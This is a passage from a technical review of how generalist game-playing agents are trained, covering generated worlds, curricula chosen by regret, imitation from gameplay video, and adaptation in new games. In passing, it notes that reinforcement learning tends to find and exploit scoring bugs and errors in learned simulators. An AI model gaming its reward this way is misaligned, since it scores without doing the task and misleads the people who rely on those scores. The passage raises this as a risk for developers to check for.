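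*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that the benefit persists at larger scale, but not as a head start on grammar. This gives some support to Han and colleagues' proposal to begin with artificial tasks with few symbols. It doesn't support their case for rewards, because Jiang and colleagues got their improvement without reinforcement learning. Their model still had to train on text or code afterwards, so the exercises helped it learn language later but didn't teach it any language themselves.

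## Reinforcement learning in generated worlds

Procedural exercises can help a language model learn to predict text, but an agent in a game also has to act, and its actions determine what it sees next. To train agents for unfamiliar tasks, researchers have replaced fixed lists of games with programs that generate new games.

In the usual method, a generator creates tasks by choosing among options that its designer programmed, such as where the walls go, which objects exist and what earns a reward. An agent learns from these tasks by reinforcement learning. In many projects, a curriculum algorithm also picks the tasks that should teach the agent the most at its current level of skill. As in POET, the reward within each task is usually an ordinary one, so any pressure towards generality comes from the variety of tasks, the curriculum, or memory that lasts between attempts.

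### Procgen and unseen levels

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much variety an agent needs within a single game. Their benchmark, Procgen, has 16 games in the style of old console games, each with a generator that varies the layout, the graphics, and where and when enemies appear. For each game, they trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on levels outside the training set. Every agent trained for 200 million steps, so agents with more levels spent less time on each level.

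In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised the score on the training levels. This is unusual because a larger training set is harder to memorise. Cobbe and colleagues think the variety of levels acts as a curriculum, so that what an agent learns on some levels helps it with others.

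They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, much as researchers do with Atari games. An agent always started on the first level and had to finish each one to reach the next. Most agents became competent at the first several levels, but when they then faced levels in random order, it was clear they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. This is good evidence that agents trained on a fixed task learn shortcuts, even when the task seems to require skill.

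Larger networks generalised better from 500 training levels, even though they had more room to memorise them. The largest had about 16 times as many weights as the smallest of the same design. In Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments, by contrast, enlarging a small network increased the number of tasks it needed to generalise.

Procgen supports the reply from scale and diversity only within individual games. Each agent trained on a single game, and as Luo and colleagues point out, success on unseen levels doesn't establish transfer to other games.

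### Choosing tasks by estimated regret

Generating levels at random wastes a lot of training, since randomly scattered obstacles, for instance, rarely form a maze. A second network can instead be trained to build levels on which the agent fails, but it can do this most easily by walling off the goal. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed choosing levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best achievable score. An impossible level has zero regret, so the network gets no reward for building one.

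The PAIRED algorithm trains three networks. The adversary builds levels, and the protagonist, which is the agent the developers want, plays them. The antagonist plays the same levels to provide an estimate of the best achievable score.

1. The adversary builds a maze by placing the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
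3. The software subtracts the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score. With $A_i$ and $P_i$ for their scores on attempt $i$, and $n$ attempts each, the estimate is

$$\text{estimated regret} = \max_i A_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i$$

4. Training adjusts the protagonist to lower this number, and the antagonist and the adversary to raise it.
5. The process repeats with a new maze.

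If the score includes a bonus for speed, the antagonist scores higher on easy mazes. The adversary then does best by building the easiest maze that the protagonist fails and the antagonist solves. As the protagonist learns to solve these mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones.

On two mazes designed by people, Labyrinth and Maze, PAIRED's protagonist succeeded in 40% and 18% of attempts. An agent trained on random obstacles solved neither, and one trained against an adversary that only tried to lower its score solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts. All three methods drew on the same set of possible mazes, so these results suggest that selecting tasks works better than sampling them at random.

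Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED minimises the largest regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the antagonist and the adversary together are doing as well as they can against the protagonist. But training several networks against one another may never reach that point. Before then, the estimate can be badly wrong, as an invented example shows:

| Level | Protagonist's average | Antagonist's best | Best achievable | Estimated regret | True regret |
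|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Room with one wall | 20 | 80 | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Long labyrinth | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Room with the goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The labyrinth has as much true regret as the room with one wall. But neither agent can solve it yet, so its estimated regret is too low, the same as for the impossible room. Luck can make the estimate too high. If a coin toss decides whether an attempt scores 100 or 0, the antagonist's best score will probably be 100 and the protagonist's average about 50. The estimated regret is then about 50, although no agent could average more than 50.

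Later methods dropped the second agent. Prioritised level replay (PLR) generates random levels, stores those with the highest estimated regret and returns to them for training. One version estimates regret by comparing the agent's best score so far on a level with the score its critic predicts. ACCEL, a successor, also makes small random changes to the stored levels.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested such estimates on a simulated robot navigating around obstacles. They collected 2,500 levels, ranging from those the robot never solved to those it always did. The estimate based on the best score so far rose slightly with the robot's success rate, but didn't correlate with how much the robot could still learn from a level. A second common estimate was slightly better but very noisy. As a result, much of the training went to levels the robot had already mastered.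 Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic causes the problem, because a robot that senses only its immediate surroundings can't predict its score accurately.

They propose scoring a level by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of attempts in which the agent succeeds. The score is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90% of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves. By default, their algorithm tests the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. For the next 50 updates, half of the training levels are drawn from these 1,000 and the other half are random.

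For the single robot, this method and the older ones had similar average success on random solvable levels. This method did better on the levels where each agent did worst, which is where a curriculum should help most. A curriculum that used a close substitute for true regret, and received only solvable levels, did about as well, so regret seems to be a sound basis for a curriculum when it is measured accurately. The new score requires tasks that have a clear success or failure and involve no luck. It also gives the long labyrinth no weight until the agent occasionally solves it, so the agent has to learn from easier levels first.

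### XLand

In Procgen and the maze experiments, the goal stayed the same from level to level. XLand, a three-dimensional world from DeepMind, also varies the goal. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines an XLand task as a combination of a world, a game and the behaviour of any other players. The generator builds the landscape from ready-made tiles, then adds objects in three colours and four shapes. A game gives each player a goal made from simple relations, such as being near an object, holding it or seeing an opponent. In hide and seek, for example, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, whose goal is to stay out of sight.

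The agent receives the view from its own position and a description of its goal, but it does not see its reward. During training, it earns a reward for every moment the goal is satisfied. DeepMind trained a population of agents on about 700,000 games, with later generations learning partly by imitating earlier ones. The software changed which tasks it gave the agents as they improved.

A good score in one game may be a poor one in another, so Stooke and colleagues rescaled the scores and tracked the agents' results from their weakest tasks to their strongest. Training aimed to improve results across this whole range. XLand therefore had an ordinary reward within each task and a generality objective that guided the choice of tasks.

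"Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents" reports that reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of tasks did not produce a generally capable agent, and that selecting tasks adaptively instead of sampling them uniformly was especially important. This supports the prediction that adaptive selection works better than a fixed set of tasks. But the fixed set came from the same generator, so the experiment doesn't show how adaptive selection would compare with a much richer fixed set.

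The final agent earned some reward on every test task that a person could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag it had not trained on. This is a low bar, because an agent earns reward by satisfying the goal for only a moment. The agent tended to use the same general behaviours across games rather than the best strategy for each one. On an unfamiliar task, for example, it might move objects around until its goal was satisfied, then stop.

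Stooke and colleagues also fine-tuned the agent on new tasks for 100 million steps, which took about half an hour on their computers. Its scores rose sharply, while agents trained from scratch for the same amount of time often failed completely. The earlier training had therefore given the agent a useful starting point, at least for new tasks in the same world.

### AdA

XLand's first agents were scored on single attempts. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) gave an agent called AdA up to six attempts at each training task. The world reset after each attempt, but AdA kept its memory. Its weights didn't change during a test, so any improvement came from in-context learning.

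In a new version of XLand, tasks could include rules that made certain objects vanish and others appear when two objects met, and the generator could hide some or all of a rule, leaving the agent to find it out. For example, the goal might be to hold a purple cube in a room that contains only a yellow sphere, a black cube and a black pyramid. Bringing the sphere and the black cube together creates the purple cube, while bringing the sphere and the pyramid together destroys both. An agent that chooses wrongly on its first attempt can choose correctly on its second if it remembers what happened.

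On new tasks that people had designed, AdA improved about as quickly as human players who had been trained to use the environment. Each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds, so six attempts took at most four minutes. "Human timescale" refers to this practice time, not to AdA's training. The first four billion training steps alone, during which a smaller network guided AdA, amount to about 17 years of continuous play if each step was one action. The human players also had years of experience with objects and space, so the comparison does little to show which kind of learner is more efficient overall.

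The Adaptive Agents Team credits three ingredients. The first is a varied set of more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. The second is a curriculum that discarded tasks that were too easy or too hard. It also used a version of PLR based only on the last attempt, which favoured tasks that were still challenging after practice. Both methods greatly improved the results. The third is a transformer that can look back over earlier attempts. An ordinary recurrent network trained with the same reward for adaptation failed to adapt, which fits Kirsch and colleagues' finding that memory is important.

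AdA also adapted better with larger networks, longer memory and a richer set of training tasks. Its adaptation could be evidence for generality objectives, because AdA was rewarded for later attempts, or for scale, because size and variety also helped. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare AdA with an agent trained on single attempts at the same tasks.

### Kinetix

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman et al., 2024) generated tens of millions of two-dimensional physics tasks from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. In every task, the agent controls the motors and thrusters and has to make a green shape touch a blue one without letting it touch a red one. Tasks with this goal can involve a walking robot, a pinball table or a car that has to jump a gap. The agent sees the position, speed and other properties of every part, so it has no hidden rules to discover. Kinetix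 therefore tests only transfer, whereas AdA's tasks also tested adaptation.

The generator discards levels that are solved when the agent does nothing. Many of the remaining levels are impossible, and these are hard to detect automatically. Matthews and colleagues found that PLR and ACCEL did no better than training on random levels. Rutherford and colleagues' results suggest that this is because both methods rely on poor estimates of regret. For their main experiments, Matthews and colleagues used the $p(1-p)$ score, which excludes any level the agent never solves.

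After five billion steps, the researchers tested agents on levels from a hand-designed set of 74. The agents solved most of the small levels zero-shot and some of the medium ones. Progress on the large levels was slow and uneven, partly because a larger share of the random training levels were impossible. None of the test levels appeared in training, but the generator could in principle have produced any of them. They were new arrangements of familiar parts with a familiar goal, much closer to unseen Procgen levels than to a new game.

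Fine-tuning gave stronger results. Matthews and colleagues pretrained an agent on random medium levels, then fine-tuned a copy on each large test level and compared it with a specialist trained on that level from scratch. The pretrained agent usually learned faster. It had failed difficult versions of two standard robot tasks, hopping and walking, before fine-tuning, but it learned to do both, which the specialists could not do reliably. On one level with many obstacles, it learned more slowly than the specialist.

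In a level called Car-Ramp, a car has to back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. The reward includes a small penalty for moving away, so the first step towards the solution lowers the score. An agent trained only on this level never reached the target in a billion steps. An agent pretrained on random levels succeeded about 5% of the time without any practice on Car-Ramp, and reliably after a little fine-tuning. The level illustrates the problem Clune described, in which an agent that follows the reward on one task gets stuck, and training on other tasks helps it find a solution. However, Matthews and colleagues stress that pretraining had this effect on only 2 of the 74 levels.

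These results are evidence against the idea that a specialist is always the better choice for a particular task. However, the pretrained agent had five billion extra steps of training on other levels. That would not be worthwhile for a developer who needed to solve only one level, but it becomes more worthwhile with each additional level that uses the same pretrained network.

### Player-1

Most of these agents started with random weights, but *Player-1* (Ouyang, Wang et al., 2026) starts with two pretrained Qwen3.5 models that can read screenshots and operate a computer. The models first learn to imitate 16.4 hours of recorded play from 172 games. They then practise in sixteen synthetic games, which cover aiming, combat, driving, navigation and menu use. The games' appearance, camera angle, layout and control sensitivity vary randomly.

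A program calculates the reward from each game's score. Each game gets an equal share of the training, so there is no regret-based curriculum, and the agent gets no extra reward for improving between attempts. The training uses the average objective on a modest number of games, with a lot of variation within each one.

The main test, MineDojo-300, consists of 300 Minecraft tasks from the thousands in *MineDojo* (2022). The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded. GameWAM is the strongest of the other systems that Ouyang and colleagues tested. 9B and 35B are the sizes of the two Qwen models in billions of weights.

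| System | Combat tasks | Gathering tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameWAM | 14.00% | 9.88% | 12.63% |
| 9B, original model | 11.75% | 4.13% | 9.21% |
| 9B, after imitation | 12.50% | 6.63% | 10.54% |
| 9B, after the synthetic games | 52.31% | 10.38% | 38.33% |
| 35B, original model | 8.69% | 6.00% | 7.79% |
| 35B, after imitation | 30.31% | 9.50% | 23.38% |
| 35B, after the synthetic games | 55.56% | 12.00% | 41.04% |

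The smaller model's rise from 10.54% to 38.33% is more informative than its lead over GameWAM, because both scores come from the same network, before and after practice in the synthetic games. Ouyang and colleagues left out the leading commercial models. They estimated that running their full set of tests on GPT-6 Astra would cost about $110,000.

About 95% of the smaller model's gain comes from combat, while success on gathering tasks, such as collecting wood, rose by less than four percentage points. Combat makes up 200 of the 300 tasks, and five of the sixteen synthetic games involve combat, including a duel with swords. The agent seems to have learned to aim and strike in three dimensions, which helps in Minecraft but is a much narrower skill than the ability to play an unfamiliar game.

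Minecraft was also familiar to the system, since about three of the 16.4 hours of recordings came from it. In a separate test on Minecraft tasks, 100 updates in the synthetic games raised the success rate from 17.67% to 51.67% when the model had first learned from the recordings, but only from 12.67% to 16.67% when it had not. The synthetic games therefore improved skills the model had begun to learn from people, but did little to teach those skills from scratch.

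Gains on other games were smaller. Across 34 browser games, the smaller model's success rate rose from 13.14% to 15.88%. In ViZDoom, a set of tasks based on the shooting game Doom, its overall score rose from 0.44 to 0.69, with large gains in precise shooting, but its score fell from 0.53 to 0.30 on the maps that combine fighting with free movement.

Ouyang and colleagues also trained the smaller model on two, four, eight or sixteen of the games, always with 25,600 episodes in total. They found that training on more games improved transfer to Minecraft. Because the amount of training was fixed, this comes close to isolating the effect of task diversity, but the larger sets also had more games that resembled the test. The sword duel appears only in the sets of eight and sixteen, and two more close-combat games only in the set of sixteen. Adding the same number of driving and menu games would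 help to show whether the number of games or their resemblance to the test mattered.

### The limits of a generator

The main objection to generated worlds is that a generator can only recombine what its designer programmed. AdA has $10^{40}$ tasks, but ten choices with 10,000 options each would give that many combinations. XLand can produce a huge number of games about holding, seeing and standing near objects, but none about bargaining or spelling, because its language for goals has no terms for them. Matthews and colleagues similarly doubt that XLand could represent the machines in Kinetix, but Kinetix is also limited, since every task in it is to make two shapes touch.

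A curriculum doesn't remove this limit. PAIRED's adversary built maze-like structures that random placement would almost never produce, and it did so without a definition of a maze. But the adversary could still place only obstacles, a goal and a starting point. Minimising the largest regret over a set of tasks also gives no guarantee about performance on tasks outside the set.

The objection applies less strongly to skills than to tasks. Player-1's synthetic games did not include Minecraft, but practice in them still helped because Minecraft also requires aiming and timing. A designer can therefore cover more games than the generator contains by identifying the skills those games share. But this works only for skills the designer has thought of, and combat transferred far better than gathering.

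Simply allowing more kinds of task also makes random generation produce fewer valid levels, as Rutherford and colleagues warn and the large Kinetix levels illustrate. A generator that could write any program could express almost any game, but nearly all its output would be useless for training.

Language models offer a way round this, because they have learned from human writing and code what a playable game looks like. Matthews and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which language models wrote simulations for training agents. Models can now write much larger games. Luo and colleagues cite an Anthropic engineer's report that Claude Fable 5.2 produced the first version of a browser-based shooting game from one prompt, in about eight hours and without human feedback. At eight hours per game, writing millions of separate games would be expensive, but a model could write new generators, each of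 which produces millions of levels.

The scoring rules also have to be right. If a mistake in the code lets an agent score without playing properly, reinforcement learning will tend to find and strengthen that behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues checked the rewards in their sixteen games with automatic tests and human review, but it would be hard for people to review thousands of games. The variety of games a language model can produce is also limited, because it draws on games people have already described, though the range is much wider than a single designer's rules would allow.

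The other proposal is to learn the world itself. DreamerV3's agents already practise inside learned world models, but each model covers only one game, so it provides more practice but no new kinds of task. Luo and colleagues report that a later system, Dreamer 4, also trains its agent inside a learned environment. A world model trained on many different scenes could supply new tasks as well. Ouyang and colleagues report that SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent, improved by practising on its own in worlds generated by a model called Genie 3, and that the improvement carried over to other Genie 3 worlds. This result extends the method beyond hand-written rules. But if the training and test worlds come from the same model, they may share its errors, just as XLand's training and test tasks shared a language for goals.

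Luo and colleagues point out that an agent can learn to exploit errors in a learned simulator, and that keeping a learned world consistent over time is still difficult. Inconsistency would be a particular problem for training like AdA's. If two objects make a purple cube on the first attempt and nothing on the second, remembering the first attempt doesn't help, so training wouldn't reinforce the habit of experimenting. A programmed world can keep a hidden rule fixed across attempts, so for now it may be better for training adaptation, even if learned worlds offer more variety.

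## Agents trained on many existing video games

Thousands of designers have made video games, so existing games differ far more in rules, controls and aims than those from any one generator. Players have also recorded huge amounts of play, which several groups have used to train generalist agents. Most rely on imitation because commercial games rarely provide the automatic rewards and fast, repeatable access that reinforcement learning needs.

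### Gato and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer

DeepMind's Gato (2022) is a single network that handles Atari games, robot control and language. It learned from a mixture of recorded demonstrations. Given a sequence of past observations and actions, it predicts the next item, much as a language model predicts the next word.

In the same year, Lee and colleagues trained a single network, the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, on recorded play from 41 Atari games and held out five others to test transfer to unseen games. The network takes the desired return as one of its inputs, which is the method Jang recommends. Luo and colleagues point out that asking for a high return can only select behaviour that the recordings contain. The recordings don't show which actions lead to high returns in the held-out games, so asking for a high return there gives the network very little information.

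The network therefore needed fine-tuning on each new game. All 46 games also ran on the same console and used the same small set of joystick actions, so even the held-out games had familiar controls. Later agents had to handle games that differed much more from one another.

### Interference between games

One cause of the negative transfer that proponents of specialisation warn about is interference, in which an update that helps with one game damages something another game needs. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the directions in which the errors on two games rise fastest. Training on both games moves the weights a small step, of size $\alpha$, against the sum of these directions. The error on game 1 then changes by roughly

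$$\Delta L_1 \approx -\alpha\left(|g_1|^2 + g_1 \cdot g_2\right)$$

The first term is the improvement on game 1 from training on it alone, and the second is the effect of training on game 2. Training on each game helps with the other if $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is positive and interferes with it if $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is negative. With interference, the agent gets worse at game 1 when the second term outweighs the first.

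Suppose a network has two weights, with $g_1 = (1, 0)$, $g_2 = (-3, 1)$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The error on game 1 rises by about 0.2, while the error on game 2 falls by about 0.7. The total error falls by 0.5, so the update improves the average objective even though it makes the network worse at game 1.

Interference is most likely when two games look alike but require different actions. If a button makes the character jump in one platform game and attack in another, the network has to recognise the game before it can choose an action, and a small network may lack the capacity to learn separate rules for each. A larger network has more capacity, but it can still learn a game poorly if that game contributes little to the total error.

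In reinforcement learning, a game with large scores can also outweigh one with small scores. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) describes one way to prevent this, used to train a small model with two billion weights on 395 browser games. The model plays each sampled game eight times, and the training software compares each score with the average of the other seven, then rescales the difference within that game. An attempt that scores 20 when the others average 10 can then count as much as one that scores 2,000 when the others average 1,000.

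It is less clear how much interference lowers performance in practice. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026), which describes an agent for Minecraft, argues that networks trained on many games often sacrifice precise control and reliability over long tasks. HiSTEVE itself averaged 85.0% on four families of Minecraft tasks, against 65.0% for the baseline that Luo and colleagues cite. But this doesn't show that HiSTEVE would have played worse if it had also learned other games, because the comparison is between two systems on one game, and HiSTEVE also has a separate planner and a detector that checks whether each subtask is complete.

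### Larger and more varied collections

Newer agents train on many kinds of games, including 3D open-world games. The table compares four of these agents. It draws on Luo and colleagues, *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark paper *GameWorld* (2026) and *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026).

| Agent | Data | Main training signal | Controls | Test beyond the training games |
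|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 | Demonstrations from several 3D worlds | Imitation, with later practice on generated feedback | Keyboard and mouse | Short tasks in held-out worlds |
| Game-TARS | 20,000 hours, including play by contractors | Prediction of recorded actions | Keyboard and mouse | Tasks across several kinds of game |
| Lumine | Recorded play | Imitation | Keyboard and mouse | Transfer to other 3D open-world games |
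| NitroGen | 40,000 hours of video from over 1,000 games | Imitation | Gamepad | Fine-tuning on held-out games |

These agents were tested too differently to be ranked. SIMA 2 follows instructions in ordinary language. If it is told to climb a ladder in a world it wasn't trained on, it has to recognise the ladder and use the controls, but it doesn't have to work out what counts as winning, because the instruction gives it the goal. Lumine completed long stretches of Genshin Impact, a fantasy role-playing game, and transferred to new games. *GameWorld* describes this transfer as involving game-specific fine-tuning, while *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* mentions only the transfer. If Lumine needed that fine-tuning, the transfer doesn't show that it can play a new game without training on it.

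NitroGen has the most varied data of the four, and its developers made a direct comparison on games excluded from training. Gameplay videos usually don't include a record of the player's controls, so the developers collected videos that show a picture of the player's gamepad with the pressed buttons lit up. The software finds this picture by comparing each video with about 300 controller designs. A network trained on eight million artificial examples then identifies the pressed buttons and joystick positions. On test recordings, it identified the buttons correctly in 96% of frames.

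The videos contained long stretches in which the player pressed nothing, and training on them made NitroGen predict "do nothing" too often. The developers therefore kept only segments with some input in at least half of the time steps, which left 55% of the original 71,000 hours. They also covered the picture of the gamepad, since a network that could see it might copy the button presses it showed instead of learning to play.

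NitroGen learns by a form of imitation called flow matching. The training software mixes a recorded sequence of 16 actions, $a$, with random noise, $\epsilon$:

$$a_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,a$$

The number $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded sequence). The network receives the mixture and a game frame and learns to predict $a - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the actions. When it plays, it starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted direction in 16 steps. This lets it produce different reasonable actions in the same situation. If half of the recorded players dodge left and half dodge right, a network that predicted the average joystick position would send the character straight ahead.

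Magne and colleagues tested NitroGen without fine-tuning on 30 tasks in ten games, with five attempts at each task. It succeeded at some tasks in games of very different styles. It did about as well on procedurally generated levels as on fixed layouts it might have seen in its training videos, which suggests that it had learned more than fixed routes. However, a new level in a familiar game tests the same kind of generalisation as Procgen.

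To test transfer, Magne and colleagues trained NitroGen on all the games in its dataset except one, then fine-tuned it on the missing game. They compared it with a network of the same design trained from scratch on that game with the same data and computation. They ran this test on two games. Training on the other games first raised task completion by an average of 25% in a role-playing game with 3D combat and 10% in a dungeon game seen from above.

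These gains are relative to the success rate of the network trained from scratch. The next table shows the results by type of task in the role-playing game, after fine-tuning on 30 hours of recorded play. The last column shows what each gain would mean if the network trained from scratch succeeded in 40% of attempts, an invented figure.

| Type of task | Relative gain from pretraining | Success rate if training from scratch gives 40% |
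|---|---|---|
| Combat | 52% | 60.8% |
| Navigation | 25% | 50% |
| Mechanics specific to the game | 5% | 42% |

The often-quoted gain of up to 52% is the best of three results in one game. The other two suggest that NitroGen learned to fight and move around in many games but learned little that helps with an unfamiliar mechanic.

The balance of the data may explain some of this. Action role-playing games account for 34.9% of NitroGen's hours and platform games for another 18.4%. Fifteen games have more than 1,000 hours each, so they make up at least three eighths of the total, while more than 150 games have an hour or less. A collection with many games can therefore cover tasks less evenly than the number of games suggests. Magne and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on the dungeon game to its style and mechanics being less common in the data.

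NitroGen's developers also warn that strategy and simulation games are scarce in its training data, because people usually play them without a gamepad. NitroGen would be poorly suited to such games anyway, because it can't plan far ahead. Its input is a single frame, since adding earlier frames brought no benefit on the action games. Without a record of earlier play, it can't learn in context, so adapting it to a new game requires changing its weights.

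### Skills that carry over

NitroGen's results don't show whether the variety of games mattered or whether the same amount of video from fewer games would have done as well. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) addressed this question in *Scaling in Games* by further training pretrained models on recorded play in 120 configurations, varying the amount of data, the diversity of the game worlds and the size of the model.

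According to Luo and colleagues, more data improved performance in the worlds the models trained on. Training on more diverse worlds improved performance in related worlds but brought limited gains in distant ones. Early in training, the models learned to use the interface, which helped in all kinds of worlds. Later they learned more about particular worlds, which helped only in those worlds and related ones.

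Early in training, an agent might learn that moving the mouse turns the camera, that pressing a certain key moves its character forward and that it can click on icons. Those lessons are useful in hundreds of games. Later, it might learn which plants restore health in one fantasy world, which helps only in games with similar plants. Continued training can therefore keep improving an agent's performance on its training games long after it has stopped helping with unfamiliar ones.

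In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) found that the error in imitating game players follows power laws in model size, data and computation, as it does in language modelling, though the exact relationship depends heavily on the task and the design of the network. These laws help developers decide how large a model to train. But the error is a misleading guide to generality, because it measures how well the network predicts the actions of recorded players, not whether it can handle a game very different from those it was trained on.

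Even interface skills transfer only to a limited extent. Luo and colleagues expect a network's visual skills to carry over to a game that looks different more easily than its control skills carry over from separate buttons to a mouse that turns a camera. NitroGen's knowledge of gamepads would be of little direct use in a game that needs a mouse.

Within those limits, interface knowledge can transfer surprisingly far. *D2E* proposes pretraining robots on recordings of computer use, including games. One of its networks infers which keys and mouse movements produced a recording, and does this well in games it wasn't trained on. This is easier than playing, because the recording shows what happened after each input and the network doesn't have to judge whether the input was a good one.

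The results of *Scaling in Games* fit the prediction that, without a reward for flexibility, training on more tasks improves performance mainly on similar tasks. But they don't rule out a threshold like the one Raventós and colleagues found in regression, where a network began to generalise only after training on thousands of tasks. A game world is much more complicated than a regression task defined by eight hidden numbers, so the threshold for games, if there is one, could require more diversity than Zhang and colleagues tested.

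Their results also suggest a stricter test for agents such as NitroGen, which is to compare them with a network pretrained on an equal amount of video from a single game with the same controls. A network that starts from scratch has to learn the interface and the new game at the same time, so a pretrained network has an advantage over it even if nothing it learned about other games is useful. Any advantage over the single-game network would come from the variety of games in the agent's training.

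### New tasks and new games

Gamer, a later agent, builds on *Scaling in Games*. Its developers continued pretraining a model on about 2,400 hours of play from public collections and Honkai: Star Rail, another fantasy role-playing game. They then trained it to follow instructions, using about 1,000 hours of annotated play from that game. Finally, they trained it by reinforcement learning, with rewards that the game environment verified.

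The developers kept two side quests out of the training data. After continued pretraining, Gamer reached 34.4% of the checkpoints in one quest and 47.9% in the other. After all the training, it reached 80.0% and 83.6%. The gains are large, but the quests belong to a game Gamer knew very well, with the same controls, menus and rules. Luo and colleagues therefore count the results as generalisation to new tasks in a familiar game. Both the annotated play and the reinforcement learning came between the two measurements, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

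Yi, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with four billion weights to reproduce the choices of hand-written programs that played two or three browser games, then tested it on two new games. Luo and colleagues report that it completed the first task in 26 of 30 attempts in one game and 24 of 30 in the other, compared with at most 19 and 12 for the other methods. This is good transfer from very few games, although the researchers could match the actions in the new games to those in the training games.

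The results were weaker on a second, longer task, which no method completed within the 100-step limit. The model made much more progress than the best alternative in Doodle Jump (39.4% against 24.3%) but slightly less in GeoDash (58.0% against 59.6%). Starting a new game competently may therefore require different skills from making steady progress in it, and short tests mainly measure how well a model starts.

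*Game2Player* (2026) used more games. A builder agent adapts web games so that software can check a player's progress, and other agents try to play them. This produced 568 environments with 3,436 tasks, and 307 hours of play. Luo and colleagues report that training on this play raised a nine-billion-parameter model's progress on the GameWorld benchmark from 30.0% to 53.1%. This is broader evidence than Gamer's two quests because the benchmark is separate from the project's own games.

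The recorded play came from two kinds of player. Some were programs that a coding model had written for particular games, and others were vision-language models, which looked at screenshots and chose actions. The better kind of data depended on the test:

| Training data for the four-billion-weight model | Progress on PlayerBench |
|---|---|
| None | 12.7% |
| 1.37 million examples from programs | 17.3% |
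| 0.19 million examples from vision-language models | 25.1% |

Training on play from the vision-language models gave better results on PlayerBench, with about a seventh as much data. *Game2Player* attributes this to the shared format, in which the game pauses at each step and the model sees screenshots and can keep notes. But on GameWorld, the best models of both sizes were trained only on play from the programs. Some of what looks like skill at unfamiliar games may therefore be familiarity with how a benchmark presents them. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that interface training has broad benefits.

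The project also gave more weight to recorded steps that led to progress and balanced the data across games. With the same number of examples, these changes raised the larger model's progress on PlayerBench from 23.9% to 28.6% and on GameWorld from 31.1% to 33.9%. This qualifies Jang's case for learning from players of every level, because although weaker play may be useful, a model with limited data still benefits from seeing the more successful steps more often. The GameWorld figures are far below the 53.1% that Luo and colleagues cite, presumably because the settings differed, so the weighting may not explain the larger gain.

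### Practice on an unfamiliar game

All these comparisons depend on when the test takes place. An agent might do badly at first in a new game and still learn it faster because of its earlier training. Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* with WARC, a small network that predicts a game's next frame instead of choosing actions.

The games came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that don't tell the player the rules. Each frame is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. WARC first trained on recordings of people playing some of the games, then watched recordings of people playing others. It worked as follows:

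1. WARC predicted the next frame from the last three frames and actions.
2. The software compared the prediction with what happened.
3. It adjusted all of WARC's weights in 20 small updates, using the newest frames and a sample of older ones.
4. WARC predicted the following frame with its new weights.

Copying the last frame gets 98.8% of the cells right, because most cells don't change. Onoda and colleagues therefore scored WARC only on the cells that a given rule had changed, such as the cells of a piece that rotates when the player steps on a tile. They tracked 69 such rules in 20 games.

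Their experiment separates transfer from adaptation by giving an untrained network the same practice:

| Starting weights | Accuracy without updates during the new game | Accuracy with updates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Not reported | 35.0% |
| Pretrained on other games | 18.4% | 69.1% |

Pretraining added 34 points when the network could practise, and it also made learning more reliable. With both pretraining and updates, WARC learned 81% of the rules, meaning that from some point until the end of the recording it predicted at least 80% of the cells each rule affected. Without pretraining it learned 49%, and without updates about 14%.

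WARC generalised beyond the frames it had seen. After it had seen a key move an object ten to nineteen times in one recording, it could predict about 80% of the changed cells when the key moved an object from a new place in another recording. But it also overgeneralised: once it had learned how an object moves, it often predicted that the object would pass through the first wall in its way.

In a second experiment, Onoda and colleagues pretrained a variant of WARC on 2 to 20 games, then let it practise on 1,000 steps from each of five held-out games. After practice, the version pretrained on 2 games predicted 26.8% of later frames perfectly, compared with 35.3% for the version pretrained on 20. Before practice, no version predicted more than 3% perfectly, so a zero-shot test would have shown almost none of the benefit of the extra games.

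The variety of games seems to have mattered more than the amount of data. A network trained on two recordings from each of 20 games reached 34.0%, while one trained on a similar amount of data, all the recordings from 4 games, reached 29.2%. Adding more than two recordings per game helped little. Accuracy on changed cells, a less demanding measure, rose from 64.8% to 68.5% with 8 games and then levelled off.

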